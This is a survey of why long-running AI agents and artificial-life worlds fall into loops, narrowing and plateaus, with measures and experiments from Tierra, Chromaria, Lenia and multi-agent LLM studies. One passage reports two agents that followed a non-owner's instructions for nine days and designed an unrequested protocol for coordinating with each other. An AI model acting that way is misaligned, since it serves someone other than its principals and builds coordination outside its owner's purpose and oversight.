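# Preventing behavioral stagnation and loops in long-running autonomous learning agents

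## What counts as stagnation in an agent that keeps running

A long-running agent is an AI system that keeps choosing actions over days or months and carries memory or learned changes forward. Most of today's examples consist of a large language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Some handle email or write code. The startup Andon Labs gave each of four models its own radio station to run, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Behavioral stagnation occurs when such a system stays active but its operator gets nothing more from the activity, because the agent repeats itself, narrows its range, stops improving or circles through old strategies. The problem is older than language models, and researchers in artificial life, who try to build evolving systems in software, have struggled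 with it for decades.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept working without making progress. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. In one run, it issued the same search three times before marking the server that came back. The server stayed on the unvisited list until it was marked, so the second and third searches returned the same coordinates as the first. An activity dashboard would still have shown a working agent.

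### How such an agent works, and where it learns

Agents of this kind all repeat the same cycle of observing, choosing an action, acting and storing the result. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as continuing until the agent completes the task or hits a bound, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a retry limit or a budget. These bounds are a reasonable safeguard for an hour-long job, but they do less for a long-running agent because something always starts the next turn.

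Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied six agents that ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. At every turn OpenClaw puts a set of text files into the model's context, the text the model can read when it chooses its next output. These files hold the agent's instructions, its persona and facts about its owner. Long-term notes and daily logs sit in further files, with a search tool to find things in them. Before the context fills up, the harness prompts the agent to save what is important and then compresses the older history into something shorter. Every 30 minutes a "heartbeat" starts a new turn, whether or not anyone has written to the agent. The agent can also edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. (In the study the heartbeats often failed to fire, and people set off most of the actions, so these agents were less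 autonomous than the design suggests.)

An agent can learn by changing its stored text or by changing its network weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Learning through text relies on in-context learning, which *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes as adapting predictions to examples or prompts without updating the model's parameters. A memory file extends this over weeks. The network on day 40 is the same as on day 1, but its input is different. Learning through weights means further training, which changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Chen and colleagues did this with their looping agents by pairing each repeated action with the later action that broke the repetition, then training the network to prefer the later one.

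The difference matters for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories of an agent at work and made two versions of each, with and without the record of the latest completed tool call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, so a summary that drops one line can undo what the agent had learned. But with compression switched on, about a quarter of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. In those runs the memory was intact and the policy failed to use it, which is a reason to change the weights. However, prolonged training can leave a network less able to learn.

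### Four forms of stagnation

An agent is in a loop when it repeats an earlier action and gets the same observation, so it learns nothing new. The server search is a loop, but it would have been ordinary work if the repeated search had returned a different answer.

Narrowing is a shrinking range of meanings or behaviors, even when the exact words or actions keep changing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and repeated this with five different models. They tracked meaning by turning each stretch of text into a vector and comparing the vectors. The vocabulary grew throughout, but the meaning soon stopped shifting and stayed close to where the conversation had begun. No weights changed during the runs. The models ran in a closed loop, where the only new input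 is the system's own earlier output or that of similar systems. This is harsher than most real deployments, which also receive outside input such as mail and test results. Still, the experiment shows that a check for exact repeats can miss narrowing indefinitely.

A system has plateaued when it stops improving or stops producing new kinds of behavior. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

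A cycle is a return to earlier strategies, often because each strategy beats the one before it but none beats all the others. Suppose an agent practices rock-paper-scissors every week against last week's version of itself. It starts with rock, learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. The log shows a win every week, but after three weeks the agent is playing rock again.

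### Repetition that an operator wants

Whether repetition counts as stagnation depends on the agent's purpose. A thermostat is supposed to read the temperature and switch the heating on or off in the same way every day, and it would be broken if it began to explore. The same repetition can be a fault in an agent that is supposed to keep learning.

An agent that uses OpenClaw's heartbeat to check a quiet inbox every half hour makes the same call 48 times a day and gets the same answer each time. By the definition of a loop, 47 of those checks are repeats, but they are still worth making because mail could have arrived in between. In the server search, only the marking that the agent had not yet done could have changed the answer. So when a log shows repeats, it helps to ask whether anything outside the agent could have changed the result since the last try. An agent in the study by Shapira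 and colleagues handled this well. When asked to watch its file system until nothing changed, it checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.

Another of their experiments is harder to classify. A researcher who did not own the agents told two of them to reply to each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly a short novel's worth of text. The conversation moved on, so it was hardly a loop, and the agents even designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. For the owner it was waste, because nobody had asked for a protocol and the task had no end point, but someone studying how agents cooperate might have valued it. To judge such a case, an operator needs to have written down beforehand what the agent is for,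 which behaviors should stay fixed and which should keep developing.

### Must every finite system repeat itself?

A simple argument seems to make stagnation inevitable. A closed deterministic system receives no outside input, and its current state fully determines its next one. If it stores n bits, it has 2ⁿ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps. From then on, it repeats the same sequence of states forever.

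Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) start their account of open-ended evolution from this bound in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They work with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 by a fixed rule. An isolated row of w cells must repeat within 2^w steps and usually repeats much sooner. In their toy example with six states, a trajectory under one rule visits only two.

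The argument is sound, but we can learn little from it about a real agent. The bound is enormous. A system with only 100 bits of memory could run at a billion steps a second for some 40 trillion years before it had to repeat a state. A system can also go a long time without repeating a state and still do nothing interesting. For example, a program that only counts upward by one uses all 2ⁿ states.

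An agent that takes in outside input, such as the news each morning, is no longer guaranteed to return to an earlier state. But its output may look new every day only because the news is new. Adams and colleagues describe a similar effect in an automaton called Rule 30, which keeps producing new patterns when its edges are open to a larger system. They attribute the novelty to the edges, since the rule itself never changes.

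Randomness also removes the guarantee of an exact repeat with a fixed period, because a model that picks its next token by chance can continue the same text differently each time. Zekri and colleagues treat a language model that reads only its own output as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The states are all the texts that fit in the model's context. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, there are about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves between them. Zekri and colleagues prove a weaker regularity: in the long run, the share of time the chain spends in each state settles to one distribution that does not depend on the prompt. Their bound on how long this takes depends on the probability of the rarest transition over a full context length, which is so small in a real model that the bound has no practical use.

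Real agents stagnate long before any of these limits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models from the GPT-4o generation paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models soon began alternating between two forms, with each version close to the one two rounds before. This happened because they favored certain phrasings and feeding the output back in strengthened the preference, not because they ran out of sentences. The alternation persisted even when the model or the prompt changed from round to round. Agents with tools can get stuck just as quickly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one anonymized model made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of samples, and another did so in 28.9%. The causes to look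 for are in the agent's policy and its inputs.

### What the opposite of stagnation would be

If avoiding repeats is not enough, an operator needs a definition of continued progress. The most precise one available is Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended to an observer if the things it produces, such as texts, designs, strategies or successive versions of the agent itself, are both novel and learnable.

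The formal version works as follows. The observer watches the system's products one by one and keeps a model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and E for the average over chance. Novelty requires:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead you look, something harder to predict is still to come. Learnability requires:

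for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: having seen more of the past always makes a given future product easier to predict.

Random noise shows why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. When a television shows static, an observer can learn the statistics of the static, so watching more helps for a while. But static fails the novelty condition, because an observer whose knowledge is frozen will on average find tomorrow's static exactly as hard to predict as today's. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise, each switch may bring a surprise. This sequence fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the prediction error.

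In all four forms of stagnation, the agent fails to produce anything new. Adding randomness, the obvious remedy, can replace one failure with another. Kong and colleagues saw something close to this when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to its maximum. One model, Phi-4, used about 36 times as many distinct words, but their measure of how much the meaning of its output shifted fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

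Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them. AdA counts as open-ended over about a month but not beyond. Taken literally, the inequalities cover every future product, so no finite period of observation can confirm them. They are more useful as a guide to what to measure. They also leave out whether the products serve the operator's purpose, except through the choice of what the observer tries to predict. Many agents don't need to be open-ended. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) places present systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. A bookkeeping agent belongs near the static end.

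### An order of work

Someone responsible for a long-running agent should first estimate its risk of stagnating. An agent that works mainly from its own output, or trains against copies of itself, is at greater risk than one whose work brings fresh problems every day. The next step is to measure vocabulary, range of meaning and task success before repairing anything, because these can move in different directions. Loops should be fixed first, since they are easy to see in the log and waste tool calls. The agent's ability to learn should be fixed next, because if it can no longer use what it finds, a push toward variety will mostly produce noise. Novelty pressure, meaning any reward, selection rule or instruction that favors behavior because it is new, makes sense only after that. The safety check has to follow every such change because, as Sheth and colleagues argue, behavior that looked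 safe at one stage may not represent the risks of what the agent does later.

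## Why evolving digital worlds plateau

Artificial life researchers want their software worlds to keep producing new kinds of organisms, as evolution has on Earth. But these worlds usually produce a burst of new forms and then plateau. Researchers can rerun a world with one rule changed, which lets them test possible causes of stagnation that would be hard to isolate in a working AI agent.

### Tierra, a world of self-copying programs

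Tierra is a block of computer memory in which short programs copy themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, its designer, the biologist Ray (1991), likened processor time to energy and memory to living space. He wrote an 80-instruction ancestor program that only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, or about 750 such programs. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns running. A program can read and run its neighbors' code, but it can write only in its own memory and in the space for its offspring.

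Random copying errors make some offspring different from their parents. In ordinary machine code almost any error breaks the program, so Ray designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerates errors better. When the memory fills up, the operating system deletes older programs to make room. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and Ray gave no scores for good behavior.

At first, programs evolved to copy themselves faster, and short parasites appeared that could reproduce only by running the copying code of a longer host. Hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. But *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) recounts that every run eventually reached a state in which the code kept changing but the only new variations were neutral, meaning that they made no difference to how well a program reproduced. *Some Techniques for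 the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports that most of the diversity appears in the earliest part of a run.

### Longer programs that were no more complex

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured whether Tierra's programs became more complex over a long run. Length is a poor guide, because a program can carry instructions that do nothing. Standish instead asked how many different programs of the same length behave identically. If ℓ is the length and ω is the number of equivalent programs, the complexity in instructions is

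C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω.

The formal definition takes the limit as ℓ grows. Suppose that 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be replaced by any others without changing its behavior. Each of those 20 positions can hold any of 32 instructions, so ω is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60. Standish tested programs from the same run against each other in pairs to find which ones behaved identically. This left 26 distinct kinds. He then estimated ω for each kind by testing mutated versions. The calculation used nearly eight years of processor time.

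Over a run of 6 billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not rise. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70. A 397-instruction program that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run had a complexity of about 34, so most of its length was junk.

Standish had given longer programs proportionally more processor time in this run, so length carried no penalty. When all programs get equal time, as in Ray's early runs, evolution reduces the ancestor to something very simple. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish looked for a setting between these two, using runs of 10 billion instructions. The best run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, but it appeared in the first half percent of the run, and after 4.1 billion instructions only simple programs arose. Standish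 calls this a small pilot study. He also points out that complexity on Earth may have grown more in the relations between species than in individual organisms, and nobody has a good measure of that. His results establish a plateau for Tierra's individual programs, but they don't show what happened to the ecosystem as a whole.

### A world with nothing left to adapt to

According to Standish, the usual explanation is that Tierra's programs quickly adapt to a fairly simple world and use up what it offers. Avida, a later system modeled on Tierra, provides some support for this. Its designers gave programs extra processor time for solving computational problems, and the programs became more complex. But Taylor notes that the designers had built in this push toward complexity by rewarding nine progressively harder problems. Once a population has earned all nine rewards, the world no longer rewards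 it for becoming more complex.

Organisms can also supply each other with problems. Tierra's best inventions came about this way, but its language allowed few kinds of interaction beyond finding, reading and running a neighbor's code. Karl Sims's virtual creatures had three-dimensional bodies in a simulated physical world, and pairs of them fought over a cube. They could block, grab or push in ways that nobody had listed in advance, and Taylor counts the resulting arms races among the most impressive results in the field. (Such races can also turn into cycles.)

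Taylor thinks small populations probably held evolution back in these worlds. Most had a few hundred or a few thousand organisms, while surveys of wild species suggest that a population typically needs about 5,000 individuals to survive. But he doubts that a larger or longer run would be enough, because making a world bigger doesn't add to the few kinds of interaction it allows.

### Takeover by one fast-spreading form

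A world can also plateau because one form crowds out everything else. The clearest examples come from Lenia, a cellular automaton whose cells take continuous values rather than only 0 or 1. Some Lenia patterns hold together, move and copy themselves. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) let these patterns evolve on a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells. Each region had its own parameters, which spread with the pattern and mutated at random, like genes.

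Chan knew that fast-expanding patterns could wipe out the rest, so he ran the simulation with and without a penalty on them. The penalty altered the genes of any pattern that grew too thick, as if oxygen could no longer reach its interior. He tested each version at a normal and a high mutation rate.

The penalty mostly changed which pattern took over. Without it, under normal mutation, copies of the starting pattern filled the world and evolution stopped. High mutation without the penalty produced great variety until a flickering, fast-expanding mass covered everything. With the penalty and normal mutation, interesting variants appeared for a while, but then the world either died out or was overrun by a slower kind of expanding pattern that escaped the penalty. With the penalty and high mutation, these slower patterns took over quickly. Chan describes typical outcomes but gives no run counts,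 so the frequency of each is unknown.

A variant called Flow Lenia conserves total mass, so a pattern cannot expand by creating material. Chan describes an unpublished Flow Lenia run by Erwan Plantec that began with 144 species. A few species and alliances of species eventually dominated the world.

Directly rewarding difference has helped little so far. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) compared two ways of choosing which patterns survive, with 50 trials of each. One rewarded only stability, and the other also rewarded distinctiveness and rarity. The extra rewards increased variety in the final population by 0.9% and lowered complexity by 1.1%. Both methods already used an algorithm that favors diversity, which may be why the difference was so small.

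### A bounded space of possible organisms

A third proposed cause is that the designer has fixed what an organism can be. A creature in Polyworld, a simulated ecology, has seven basic actions, including eating, mating and attacking, and evolution cannot add others. An organism in Tierra is always a string of code with a virtual processor, and the processor cannot evolve. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) contrasts exploration in machine learning, which searches a space of fixed size, with biological evolution, which enlarges the space it searches.

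But Tierra did not run out of programs, since there are about 10¹²⁰ possible programs of 80 instructions, far more than any run could try. Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because similar instruction sets can express any computation. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, accepts that a finite space can be large enough for all practical purposes. He argues that the more interesting kinds of novelty depend on what the building blocks can do. A physical part has many properties, so a structure that evolved for one purpose can also serve another, while most digital parts have only the function a programmer gave them.

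Fixed rules may also limit these worlds. Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing a cellular automaton's rules over time. Only rules that depended on the system's own state kept producing open-ended behavior as the system grew.

### Survival rules and the Chromaria experiments

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, turned such ideas into four conditions that they believe any open-ended evolving system must meet:

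- An organism must pass a minimal criterion, meaning some nontrivial task, before it can reproduce. The first organism must pass it too.
- New organisms must create new ways of passing the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
- The organisms' own behavior must determine where and how they interact with the world.
- The design must put no ceiling on how large and complex an organism can become.

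Chromaria is a world built to test these conditions. Its creatures have colored bodies and neural networks that control their movement. Each creature gets one attempt to "plant" itself, which succeeds if its colors are close enough to those of the ground beneath and in front of it. It then stays there permanently and gets a turn to reproduce. At first, only the world's colored borders offer a match, but every planted body becomes new colored ground for later creatures. The creatures don't explicitly compete, since every one that plants successfully gets to reproduce.

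In the control version of the experiment, Soros and Stanley removed the condition that organisms create opportunities for each other. Creatures could not sense planted bodies, so the original borders and background remained the only places to plant. They ran each version ten times, five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread out and diversified in every normal run and in none of the control runs. They measured this by sampling each creature's position ten times and calculating the variance. For one starting creature, the average variance was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the controls. For the other, it was 1,579 in the normal runs and 625 in the controls.

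This is good evidence that interaction mattered in Chromaria. But part of the gap follows from the setup, because creatures with fewer places to plant will take less varied paths. The normal runs also stopped at 50,000 reproductions, so they might have plateaued if they had continued. The experiment didn't test the other three conditions.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley then tested the minimal criterion by varying how closely a creature's colors had to match the ground. In one group, they let every creature reproduce whatever it did. Each of the 50 runs started from the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. To track variety, they divided the possible body colors into 216 bins and counted how many the breeding population had occupied at some point in a run.

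| Required match | Runs | Average color bins filled, of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The most varied behavior, with more disorder |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Creatures lost the ability to plant, and the world stopped changing |

Evolution stagnated at both extremes. The strict rule kept creatures close to their ancestor's colors. Without any rule, nothing preserved the ability to plant, and many creatures ended up crashing into walls.

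Identifying the healthy worlds required both the count of color bins and the share of creatures that planted successfully. The forgiving runs and the runs with no criterion both reached the maximum count of color bins, but the share of successful planters roughly doubled over time in the runs with a criterion and fell to zero in those without one. That share would also be misleading on its own, because it rose under the strict rule, where almost nothing new appeared. The best threshold is probably specific to Chromaria, and the use of a single starting creature limits the result further.

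### Taylor's five requirements

In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) proposes five requirements and claims that together they are sufficient for open-ended evolution. Individuals must be robust enough to reproduce. The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions. Parents must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. Mutations must often lead from one viable organism to another. Finally, something must keep driving the population to change.

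Taylor agrees with Soros and Stanley that complexity needs room to grow and that organisms should keep changing each other's circumstances, which is Taylor's main source of evolutionary drive. Taylor puts more weight on whether evolution can get from one organism to another. A complex organism may be possible in principle but unreachable, because every route to it passes through forms that cannot survive. This seems a good answer to Ray's argument that machine code can express any computation. However, Taylor's list has no minimal criterion beyond surviving long enough to reproduce, and the results from Chromaria suggest that the difficulty of doing so matters a great deal.

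The requirements can also conflict. In Core War, a forerunner of Tierra, programs could overwrite one another, and evolution did not last. Tierra's memory protection solved that problem but isolated the programs, which weakened the drive for further change. Taylor bases his argument on biology and the record of earlier systems, and he offers no experiment of his own.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

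Researchers often judge whether a world has plateaued using evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long the parts of an evolving system persist. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applies them to the Tree of Life Simulation, where agents move around a 50-by-50 grid, eat each other and clone themselves with mutations.

The researcher first decides what to count as a component. It can be a gene, an individual or a species. De Pinho and Sinapayen chose genes, and defined a gene as one value of one inherited trait, such as "speed = 3". A component gains one point of activity for every time step in which it exists, and its activity drops to zero when it disappears. Adding up all the components gives the total activity at time t:

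A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), where aᵢ(t) is the activity of component i.

A system passes the basic test if the total keeps growing. The test is weak because a frozen world can pass it. If the same 100 genes survive forever and nothing else happens, the total still grows by 100 at every step.

Luck can also keep a gene alive, so the method needs a neutral control run, or "shadow". Every birth or death in the real run triggers a matching one in the shadow, but in the shadow chance alone determines which component gains or loses a member. The researcher resets the shadow to match the real run at regular intervals to keep the two from drifting too far apart. A component now gains a point when it exists only in the real run, loses a point when it exists only in the shadow, and gets nothing when it exists in both. The frozen world scores zero under this rule because it has no births or deaths, so its shadow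 is frozen too.

The stricter test requires that the total and median of these corrected scores keep growing and that new components keep becoming significant. To count as significant, a component's score must exceed the absolute value of the most negative score, which indicates how large a score chance can produce. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes another way to set the threshold, using the point where the plotted curves of activity scores from the real and neutral runs cross.

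De Pinho and Sinapayen ran their simulation 20 times for 2 million steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, leveled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. No run passed the stricter test. New activity was almost always zero, and the corrected totals fell below zero, perhaps because the shadow's random selection preserved more variety. Since even a frozen world can pass the basic test, the 8 passes are weak evidence. The failures aren't conclusive either, because de Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and the simulation might do better if species were treated as the components.

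A more basic objection to the method is that a system can keep producing components that persist longer than chance would predict without producing anything an observer would find interesting. A few systems have passed the full test, beginning with Geb, a grid world whose creatures evolve neural networks. But Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, point out that these systems remain far from the diversity and complexity of nature. The test could also miss novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that researchers usually choose in advance what to track, whereas an open-ended system may create novelty of a kind they did not foresee.

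*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so. An experiment that removes one condition, as in Chromaria, is more informative for someone trying to fix a plateau.

### Does any of this apply to a single AI agent?

Unlike the populations in digital worlds, an AI agent has no offspring by default, so natural selection has nothing to act on. Its changes are also more directed than mutations, because a language model can reason about what to try next. And it starts with a repertoire learned from a vast amount of human text, while Tierra started with a program of 80 instructions. The time a digital world took to plateau is therefore almost useless for predicting how long an agent will take.

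Some of the causes do not depend on reproduction, however. Taylor argues that if individuals do not interact and the rule for evaluating them never changes, they will reach a local optimum, where no small change is an improvement, and stay there. The argument requires only variation and a tendency to keep what scores better. An agent that trains on a fixed reward has both, and so does an agent with fixed weights that saves its successful methods to a file and reuses them.

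The argument about running out of problems also applies well to learning agents. Hughes and colleagues think AdA, the DeepMind agent described earlier, leveled off partly because its tasks weren't rich enough, and researchers give a similar explanation for Tierra. Based on Chromaria, one question to ask about any agent is whether its finished work makes new work possible. An agent can use a program it writes today as a tool for tomorrow's task, but only if the harness lets it find and run that program.

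The limit on variation is harder to judge for learning agents. An agent with a short list of tools is limited much like a Polyworld creature, which has seven actions. An agent that can write and run code has almost no formal limit on what it can do, but the same was true of Tierra's programs, and they still plateaued. Takeover is the weakest part of the analogy, because Lenia's patterns compete for space and an agent's behaviors do not. The nearest equivalent would be one habit filling an agent's memory or policy until the agent rarely tries anything else.

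The minimal criterion corresponds in practice to the check that a result must pass before an agent stores it and builds on it. If the check accepts only close copies of earlier successes, the agent's behavior may narrow. If it accepts everything, the memory may fill with varied but useless material, and measuring variety alone would not reveal the problem. Chromaria gives a reason to test both extremes, though how strict the check should be will depend on the task.

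Taylor also suggests enlarging a digital world by connecting it to the internet, for example by letting simulated stock traders discover new sources of data. Many of today's agents already have internet access, which removes one limit of the early worlds. But an agent that gets the same reward for using its old sources has little reason to look for new ones.

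## How far today's AI agents drift toward repetition

When language models talk to each other with no task, they plateau quickly, and each model tends to fall into its own characteristic pattern. Among agents with real jobs, some settle into a routine that achieves little, while others have improved over months or helped produce new results.

### Three agents with nothing to do

Kong and colleagues ran the longest of the controlled conversations, at 1,000 rounds each. They tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in three runs each. Each run had three agents, and each agent received a name and a short prompt saying it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action it wanted. In each round, the agents spoke in random order and the others reacted. A separate model identified whom each message was meant for but did not contribute to the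 conversation. Each agent saw the most recent rounds plus older passages retrieved from a long-term memory, much as a deployed agent would. Replies could be up to 200 tokens long.

Kong and colleagues cut each run into blocks of ten rounds and compared the vectors that represent each block's meaning. Their main measure is the distance of block t from the first block:

D(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(1)), where e(t) is the vector for block t.

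Cosine distance equals 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten. In the second half of the runs, the distance grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no growth. Between rounds 801 and 1,000, the agents still introduced 0.70 new words per 100 words, twice what random draws from the same overall word frequencies would give.

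The vectors seem to capture meaning. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as the distance rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

However, distance from the start is a poor measure of narrowing, because a run can stay equally far from its start and still cover new ground. Two other measures from the same study avoid this problem. The Vendi Score, which rates how varied a set of texts is, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the runs to 0.696 in the last third, a drop of about 3% with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, gave a clearer result. The effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and the mix of topics changed less from one block to the next.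 The topic entropy behind this count fell under all 60 combinations of settings and random starts that Kong and colleagues tried. The topic results are their best evidence that the range of meanings shrank, since distance from the start shows only that the runs stopped moving away.

### Do people narrow too?

To judge whether 0.19 is low, Kong and colleagues needed a human baseline, so they collected 2,000 discussion threads from Reddit and measured how far each comment was from the first one. By the 92nd message, the average distance was 0.75 in the human threads and 0.46 in the models' conversations. Part of the gap comes from differences in message length, and correcting for them reduced the overall gap from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

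But most of the gap was there by the second message, when the distances were 0.69 for people and 0.28 for models, so the models' distance grew more over the following 90 messages. A Reddit thread also draws many strangers, who may be answering the original post rather than each other.

In a second, better-matched comparison, Kong and colleagues gave six Reddit questions to groups of three agents and compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human conversation. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models, and the Vendi Scores were 0.56 and 0.25. Adjusting for the number of people taking part narrowed both gaps but did not close them. During the conversation, the models' Vendi Score fell by only 0.015, while the human score rose by 0.025.

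These models' responses are much less varied than those of a crowd of people from the first few messages, and they become slightly less varied over time. An operator who compares an agent's hundredth day only with its first would miss most of the difference between the agent and people.

### Thirteen changes that did not restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 ways of keeping the conversation broad, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They varied the sampling temperature, the length of replies, the prompts, the memory, the number of agents and the software framework. They also mixed different models in one conversation and tried models with fewer safety restrictions. None of the 13 reliably produced a broader conversation that still made sense.

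Prompting the agents for variety did little. One prompt instructed each agent to treat its memory as a blacklist and to change at least three things every time, such as the topic, the setting or the format. Another set up a research brainstorming session in which one agent proposed ideas, one criticized them and one kept separate lines of thought going. Some models improved on some measures, but neither prompt helped consistently. The brainstorming result matters because those agents did have a goal, although they had nothing outside the conversation to test their ideas against.

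Penalizing repetition directly was worse than doing nothing in one test on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The software penalized any next word that would bring a reply close to something from the previous three rounds. The average distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110, and the average difference between separate runs fell by half. Removing GPT-4-mini's long-term memory also reduced both measures. Moderate temperatures generally produced the most movement, while the maximum turned the text into scraps of code and several languages.

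To encourage variety, Kong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for moving away from the previous two rounds, the opening of the run and the other agents' messages. The transcripts showed that the agents had jumped once into nonsense and stayed there. Their distance from the start rose sharply, but when the researchers measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, most of the gain disappeared and the remainder was not statistically significant. One run consisted largely of the phrase "next step" in several languages. The difference between runs also rose, because each run settled on different nonsense.

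When Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated passages into the prompts every 30 rounds, the conversation moved away for a while and then returned to where it had been. They did not store these passages in the agents' memory, so the agents could not easily return to them. New input that an agent can keep and build on might have more effect, but they did not test this.

These failures rule out some easy fixes, but many others could still work. Most changes were tested in only one version, and several on only one model. With only three runs per condition, the standard error of the measure of difference between runs averages 0.066, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

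### Why the range shrinks

Models might drift toward repetition because they keep agreeing with each other. Kong and colleagues tested this by altering the internal activity of Llama 3 8B so that its preference for agreeing answers fell by 58%. The altered model would not plainly agree that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations still narrowed as before. A single agent that read only its own earlier output also leveled off, so the effect does not require a partner.

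Kong and colleagues suspect a feedback process instead. Language models have small components called attention heads, which pick out the parts of the context that matter for the next word. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and make the model more likely to produce whatever followed it there. This helps the model copy a name correctly, but in a closed loop, every repetition adds another copy to the context for these heads to find.

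To look for this, Kong and colleagues fed the conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 moments when induction heads were active. The repeated continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of them. On average, it scored 3.9 higher than a matched alternative on the model's internal scale, making it roughly 50 times as likely. The heads' pull toward earlier text also grew modestly during the run.

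This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody switched the heads off to test whether the conversation would stay broad, and results from one small model may not hold for the larger ones. The study also found that words that were rare early in a run tended to disappear later, while common words kept appearing. Some of that would happen by chance, because a rare word is less likely to come up again.

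### Each model has its own end state

Models still differ from one another after their output narrows. After hundreds of rounds, a simple classifier could still tell apart the five models studied by Kong and colleagues by their text. It gave the right model an average probability of between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Researchers call such an end state an attractor, a region that a system tends to reach from different starting points and then stays near.

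Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One agent argued for a proposition and the other against it. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the manner of the debate more than its subject. When both agents were copies of the same model, their replies began in a shared region and moved toward a region typical of that model.

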